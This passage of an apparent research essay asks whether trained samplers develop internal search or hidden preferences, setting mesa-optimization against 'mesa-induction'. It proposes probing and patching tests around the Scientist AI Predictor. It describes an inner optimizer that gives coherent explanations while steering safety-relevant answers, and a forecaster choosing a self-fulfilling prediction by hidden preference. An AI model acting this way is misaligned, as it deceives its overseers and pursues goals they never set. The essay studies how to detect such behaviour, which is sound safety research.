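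Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say an inner optimizer in the weights remains a concern, particularly one that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

### Searching without steering

A network can also search just to compute a sum. Under target A, the completion 111 has a value of 21, which is the amount it contributes to the total. The calculation doesn't consider what happens after the sampler has written the string. If the network sums over every completion, it isn't looking for high-scoring ones, so it falls outside Hubinger and colleagues' definition. A selective search comes closer to meeting that definition, but it may rank completions only by how much they are likely to add to the sum.

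Some alignment researchers call this kind of process "mesa-induction", to distinguish it from mesa-optimization. The trained network runs its own inference procedure but has no aim beyond predicting well. On this view, evidence that a language model plans ahead may only be evidence of how it makes predictions. The boundary isn't sharp, because a network with limited time has to choose what to compute next. Those choices can be described as a modest form of agency, though choosing which completion to examine is very different from choosing what should happen in the world.

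*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) draws a related distinction. A selection process constructs candidates, evaluates them and outputs one, and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every decision has consequences. A chess program does both when it controls its side of a game by searching through possible moves. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without searching, and Demski suggests that a powerful controller could be badly misaligned even if it never searched.

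By this description, every step-by-step sampler is a controller, whether or not it searches internally. It follows one path, cannot take back a digit, and each step narrows its later options. But it controls only the object it is building. To steer the world, it would have to choose steps based on what happens when someone uses the object.

This distinction is less clear when a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. Suppose that publishing a 10 per cent chance of a bank failure leaves the chance at 10 per cent, but publishing 80 per cent starts a panic that raises it to 80. Either forecast would be accurate if published, so a network could choose between them according to a hidden preference without losing accuracy. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would have the Predictor estimate what follows from each possible published answer and let separate, inspectable code choose which to publish.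 This removes the choice from the network, provided that its estimates are honest.

### If the tests find no lookahead

If a sampler passes its accuracy checks and neither probes nor patching finds any representation of particular futures, the simplest explanation is that it learned a flow estimate. Under that explanation, the network has no internal ranking of futures at the steps tested that could follow the wrong objective, which would weaken the case for a mesa-optimizer.

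A negative result wouldn't show that the network has no preferences. A direct estimate can have a built-in bias, like the classifier that gives double weight to one class, and Demski's thermostat shows that steering doesn't require search. The experimenter would still need to compare the outputs with the exact probabilities and look for errors that consistently favour one kind of object. The negative result is also informative only if the same tests detect lookahead in a network known to have it.

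### If the lookahead follows the exact flows

Suppose the network represents several continuations, its values for them match the exact flows, and changing a value shifts the current step by the predicted amount. This would be the best evidence for mesa-induction. The network would be searching, but its values on the tested targets would not reflect a second objective.

The result would not show whether the reward is safe. A faithful search adds no goal of its own, but it carries out any goal the target contains. For example, if the reward is drug-likeness, a perfectly faithful sampler favours drug-like molecules. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues raise a similar concern about asking Scientist AI for plans, because sampling high-probability plans could resemble maximizing a reward.

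The match would also have to hold on unfamiliar targets where simpler rules fail. It would be useful to measure how easily someone could redirect the search, too. If changing a few weights made the network apply a different ranking to every target, coordinated errors would be easier to produce than a count of independent errors implies.

### If the ranking departs from the flows

A network's values may differ from the exact flows for more ordinary reasons than having its own goal. It may leave out small completions to save computation, or it may have learned a shortcut that worked on its training targets. The next table compares the correct probability of starting with 1 to the probabilities from two faulty rules. One uses only the best completion after each first digit. The other adds up all completions but counts strings that end in 1 twice.

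| Target | Exact | Best completion only | Strings ending in 1 count twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| A with the rewards of 110 and 111 swapped | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The swap exposes the difference because it moves the large reward from a string that ends in 1 to one that ends in 0, which affects only the rule that favours a final 1. On target B, all three rules give the same first step, although the third would produce too many strings that end in 1.

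The third rule is a preference in the same sense as the double weight in Fornasiere and colleagues' classifier, but it is about the last digit of a string. To call it a goal about the world, the experimenter would have to show that the favoured feature represents an outcome outside the sample and that the network still favours this outcome when it is described differently.

Further tests could help distinguish a real preference from an error due to limited computation or a learned shortcut. An error due to limited computation should shrink when the network gets more layers, and a shortcut should weaken after training on targets where it fails. A real preference should appear across many unrelated targets and several training runs, and removing the activation responsible should restore the correct probabilities on all of those targets. A preference that persists through long training on targets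 that penalize it would be much more worrying than an error confined to unfamiliar inputs.

### From sixteen spins to a large inference network

Finding search in a small sampler would show that this kind of training can produce it, but not how often larger networks develop search or what those networks would rank highest. A negative result would be even harder to generalise to larger networks. A 16-spin problem may be easy enough to estimate directly, without search, and lookahead may develop only in larger networks, as planning did in the language models Hanna and Ameisen studied.

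A spin of +1 also stands for nothing outside the sample, so even a strong bias towards it would not be a preference about the world, whereas the Predictor would handle statements about people, AI systems and possible harms. Nobody could calculate the Predictor's exact probabilities to check whether a ranking departs from them. This is one reason to combine the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls, as *AI Safety* (2026) recommends.

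What internal search implies about agency also depends on how the network was trained. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues plan to train the long-term version from scratch, but their short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail. Any search in that model might come from its earlier training, which a spin sampler trained from random weights doesn't have. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that training on human text can produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified, and that later reinforcement learning can strengthen it.

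An intermediate experiment could narrow the gap. The experimenter could fine-tune a language model to answer questions about 20 true-or-false statements, given a full description of how the statements depend on one another. There are 1,048,576 possible combinations of truth values, few enough to calculate every answer exactly. Some statements would describe harmful events and others harmless ones, and the experimenter would swap their wording while keeping the probabilities the same. A network without preferences should give the same answers after the swap. If it consistently gave lower probabilities to the harmful events, patching could show whether the bias came from an internal ranking of outcomes or from a direct association with the words.
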